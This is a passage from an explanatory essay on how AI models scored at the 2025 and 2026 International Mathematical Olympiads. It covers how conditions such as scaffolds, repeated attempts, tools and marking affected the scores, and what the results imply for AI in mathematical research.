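That is probably true, and it is a strong argument against the idea that the aids alone could have produced the proofs. But Tao was writing about students good enough to compete at the Olympiad, who might or might not reach bronze. Such students already have some ability for the aids to build on, and AI models in mid-2025 did too. Google's public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 13 of the 42 points in MathArena's test, so it was much closer to Tao's struggling contestant than to an ordinary teenager.

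### Why this exam could show little under any rules

In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Greg Burnham argued that the mix of problems made the exam a poor test, whatever the rules.

Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and blogs as vEnhance, rates Olympiad problems for difficulty. He gave P1 a 5, P4 and P5 each a 15, P2 a 20, P3 a 25 and P6 a 50. Since 2000, only one other exam has had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems have been rated 50.

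AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five at the 2025 IMO. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's US olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. So Burnham saw no new ability in the five solutions, and the failure on P6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress. The exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, which might have revealed a new ability. The new models' 35 points in 2025 therefore do not prove that they had overtaken AlphaProof, which scored 28 on different problems.

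P3 is an example of what Burnham meant by a problem that can be solved by taking the obvious steps. It concerns functions f from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers, where f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. An obvious first step is to set a and b to the same number n, which shows that f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n). Since f(n) divides the second term, it must also divide n^n. Trying prime numbers next shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or every value of f is a power of 2. A bit more work shows that f(n) is never more than 4n, and an example that reaches 4n completes the solution. The models' proofs took these steps with small variations.

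P1, the easiest problem for people, gave the models more trouble. When there are at least four lines, one of them must run along a side of the triangle of dots. Removing that line and its dots gives the same puzzle with one fewer line, and repeating this leaves only the case of three lines to check. Chen's solution makes the step in a sentence, but both companies' models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham guessed that they lacked the spatial intuition to see it and needed extra thinking time to compensate. No public model solved P1 in MathArena's test. If Burnham is right, the computing budget mattered even on the easiest problem.

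Burnham saw an advance in reliability. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and each model's five proofs had no logical gaps. Such reliability matters outside mathematics too, because many kinds of work are hard to check automatically even though experts can recognize good results.

But a model may have made several full attempts for one submission, and neither company disclosed how many its model made or who chose among them. Of all the results, the one Burnham found most informative therefore depends most on this missing information.

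### The same models under different conditions

Tao's claim that conditions affect scores is easy to test by keeping the model the same and changing only the conditions. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) solved the first five of the exam's six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that had earned 13 points in MathArena's test. They built a scaffold of prompts and software that made the model retry, check and revise its work, without training it further.

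The model first writes a solution and then gets a second round of thinking to improve it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens (pieces of words) for thinking at a time, and the first draft almost always used them all. Next, a new prompt makes the model act as a strict marker and list every error and gap. The model can remove mistaken complaints from the list before revising the proof. The scaffold repeats the checking and revising, accepting a proof only if it passes five checks and rejecting it if serious faults keep turning up. Huang and Yang switched off web search, code and all other tools, and the solver prompt in their October 2025 version has no hints about particular problems. The scaffold also solved five problems with two other models, Grok-4 and GPT-5.

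The jump from 13 points to a gold-medal score overstates what the scaffold does for a single run. MathArena had already given the models considerable help. For each of four entries per problem, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and MathArena marked the winner. The published score of 31.6%, or 13.25 points, must be an average, since markers give whole points. Huang and Yang, by contrast, ran their procedure "some number of times" to get a correct solution, so the comparison is between an average and a success in at least one run. Epoch AI also pointed out that nobody had pre-registered or independently verified the result.

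A later contest gives clearer evidence. After Huang and Yang published their code, MathArena ran the scaffold with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The model scored 94.5% with the scaffold, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 92nd. The method was public before the exam and someone other than its developers ran the test, which is most of what Tao had asked for, but the scaffold still made a large difference to the score.

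*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* includes another comparison of this kind, for a fairly small model called SU-01. On the 2025 IMO, SU-01 scored 21 points when answering directly, enough for bronze, and 35 with extra test-time compute. Most of the gain came from P1 and P3, which each rose from one point to seven, while P6 stayed at zero. On the 2026 US olympiad, extra compute raised its score from 15 to 35, again with one problem stuck at zero. The 2025 IMO solutions had long been online when SU-01 was tested, which could have inflated both IMO scores, so the gap between them is more informative than either score.

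ByteDance's score likewise rose from 30 points to 35 with additional attempts. The change is smaller, but lenient marking can't explain it because Lean had checked the proofs.

In each of these IMO comparisons, the same model scored between 5 and about 22 points higher with extra help. That supports Tao, and the range of scores is wider than Mowshowitz suggested, from below bronze to gold. But no model solved P6 even with the extra help, and OpenAI's model had also failed to solve it despite heavy computing.

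The comparisons also make it less clear that AI had leapt ahead in July, because part of the gap between the public models' scores and the gold-medal scores apparently came from how people ran the models. OpenAI and Google may well have had much better models too, but it is impossible to tell from their scores alone how much each factor contributed.

### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 Olympiad took place in Shanghai. Seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, and the gold cut-off fell to 29. Within two days of the contest's end, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a social media company known in English as RedNote, had announced AI scores of 42.

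RedNote told reporters that no large language model had previously earned a perfect score "under the IMO's official judging process". InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a set period. RedNote added that the test strictly forbade human intervention and that the organisers marked the solutions.

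This was an improvement on 2025, because a ban on human intervention covers the hints and hand-picking on Tao's list, if someone enforced it. But InternetUA does not say who wrote the rules, when the companies received them, how long the submission period was, or what limit, if any, applied to computing. It also does not list the entrants, and says only that other laboratories might announce results in the following days, so a company that did badly could still have withheld its result.

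Huawei's entry shows why the missing details matter. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, reported that the IMO had specially invited Huawei, whose entry was an agent built for contests and not a general-purpose model. It could translate problems into formal language and call outside programs to do algebra and draw geometric figures, while students have only pen and paper. If Huawei and RedNote competed under the same rules, those rules allowed such tools, and two scores of 42 could reflect quite different amounts of help.

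Huawei and RedNote could both still call themselves first. 钟 credited Huawei with the first perfect score by an AI agent, while Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited RedNote with the first by an AI model. RedNote's dots-note-3.0 was still in beta and was the lightest of three planned versions. The company promised to release it openly "in the near future", which would let outsiders repeat the test, although not under the original conditions.

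The submission period also matters because Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* are dated 17 July, the day after the exam. From then on, any system with web access could potentially look up the answers, even if no person intervened.

Organisers can set the conditions for AI entrants in advance, as another contest shows. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students held in August 2026, published its rules for AI entrants in June. Companies had to register by 15 July, would receive the tasks when each student round began, and had six hours to submit on each of two days (IOAI, 2026). Registration also gives the organisers a list of who intended to compete, which makes it harder for a company to withdraw unnoticed.

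### Tests of models that anyone can use

By 2026 outsiders could test the systems themselves instead of relying on company entries. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four had scored 42. Das also reported time and cost, which OpenAI had declined to give in 2025. Claude Fable 5, for example, took about 2.5 hours and cost $51.

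Cline, which makes a coding agent, got different results for two of the same models. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Claude Fable 5 scored 41 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 35, losing three points on P2 and four on P6. A one-point difference might come down to the marker, but seven points separate a perfect paper from the 35 that made headlines in 2025. Cline warned that small changes to prompts, retries and problems with the companies hosting the models could all shift the scores.

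The 12 cents in Cline's title refers to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that scored 30, one point above the gold-medal cut-off. Cline made several attempts with every model and kept the best score on each problem, so the markers' scores determined which attempts counted. This matches Tao's example of a team leader who hands in only the best script, but Cline disclosed it, so readers can discount the score accordingly. Cline also fixed faults in its software after seeing the first results. The price leaves out the other runs, and someone who paid 12 cents for one attempt would have no assurance of a gold-medal score.

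Anthropic disclosed more about the attempts in its own test of Claude Opus 5. The model had no tools or scaffold and could write at most 256,000 tokens per attempt. It produced four solutions to each problem, and a panel of three AI models judged all 24 to be correct. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen by its position in the packet rather than its quality, and gave each seven points. Anthropic also reported that when an attempt reached the token limit, it tried again with the model set to think less, and that one of the solutions came from such a retry.

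Reporting every attempt solves the best-of-n problem. If each attempt had an 88% chance of success, and the attempts were independent and equally hard, 24 successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time. The true success rate is therefore probably higher than 88%.

The table sets these tests against the conditions that Tao raised.

| Test | Marking | Tools | Attempts | Time or computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
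| Huawei | Entered at the IMO's invitation | Algebra and geometry programs | Number not given | Deadline of unstated length |
| RedNote | IMO organisers | Not given | Number not given; no human intervention | Deadline of unstated length |
| Anthropic | AI panel; human experts for one solution per problem | None | Four per problem, all counted | 256,000 tokens per attempt |
| Cline | Two AI models, with a third for disagreements | Only a tool for submitting | Several; best score counted | Price of the best run |

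Anthropic's test is the most informative about reliability, but Anthropic set its own conditions and published them with the result, so the test does not meet Tao's demand for a method that the competitor did not choose. Official markers graded RedNote's entry, but far less detail is available about the run. The two tests were not run under the same controlled conditions, and a perfect score makes comparison even more difficult, because two models with 42 points may differ greatly on harder problems.

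Mowshowitz has turned out to be right on the broader question. Showing that AI can solve Olympiad problems no longer takes a secret model or a million-dollar run. Cline's best run with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and cost $3.23.

### From Olympiad problems to research

In July 2025 it was less clear what Olympiad scores implied about research. Kevin Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. He called it "entirely unclear" whether AI would get from high-school techniques to modern research. The mathematician Daniel Litt thought a gold-medal score was immensely impressive, but said there was obviously no clear sign that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu was more optimistic and would not have been surprised if models contributed to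 original mathematics within a year.

Cline noted that in 2026 models became able to solve many of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November 2026, 16 months after the gold-medal announcements. Litt had allowed that some of the obstacles might soon be overcome, and Buzzard had described an open question, so neither had ruled out rapid progress. But it would have been badly wrong to read their caution as a forecast of slow progress.

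Tao's thread made no such forecast. A correct proof of a famous conjecture shows that AI can contribute to one, however many attempts came before it. But a mathematician with a different problem can't estimate how likely the same system is to succeed, or what it would cost, without a count of the failed attempts.

OpenAI left the same gap when it published AI solutions to ten long-standing research problems in the summer of 2026. It said each solution cost less than $2,000 but, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026*, did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. If, hypothetically, it had spent that much on each of 100 problems, the ten solutions would have cost about $20,000 each, though the proofs would be just as correct.

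Tao's 2026 essay for the International Congress of Mathematicians draws on First Proof, a controlled test of AI on new research problems. Choosing the problems beforehand means that failures count as well as successes. Marking is harder than at the Olympiad, though, because new research lacks the Olympiad's 91 coordinators and long-established marking scheme. For the second batch of problems, the organisers paid experts to meet at Harvard for two days of intensive review, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. A proof passed if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, roughly what a journal means by "accept with minor revisions". Some answers were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain even with independent problems and paid markers.
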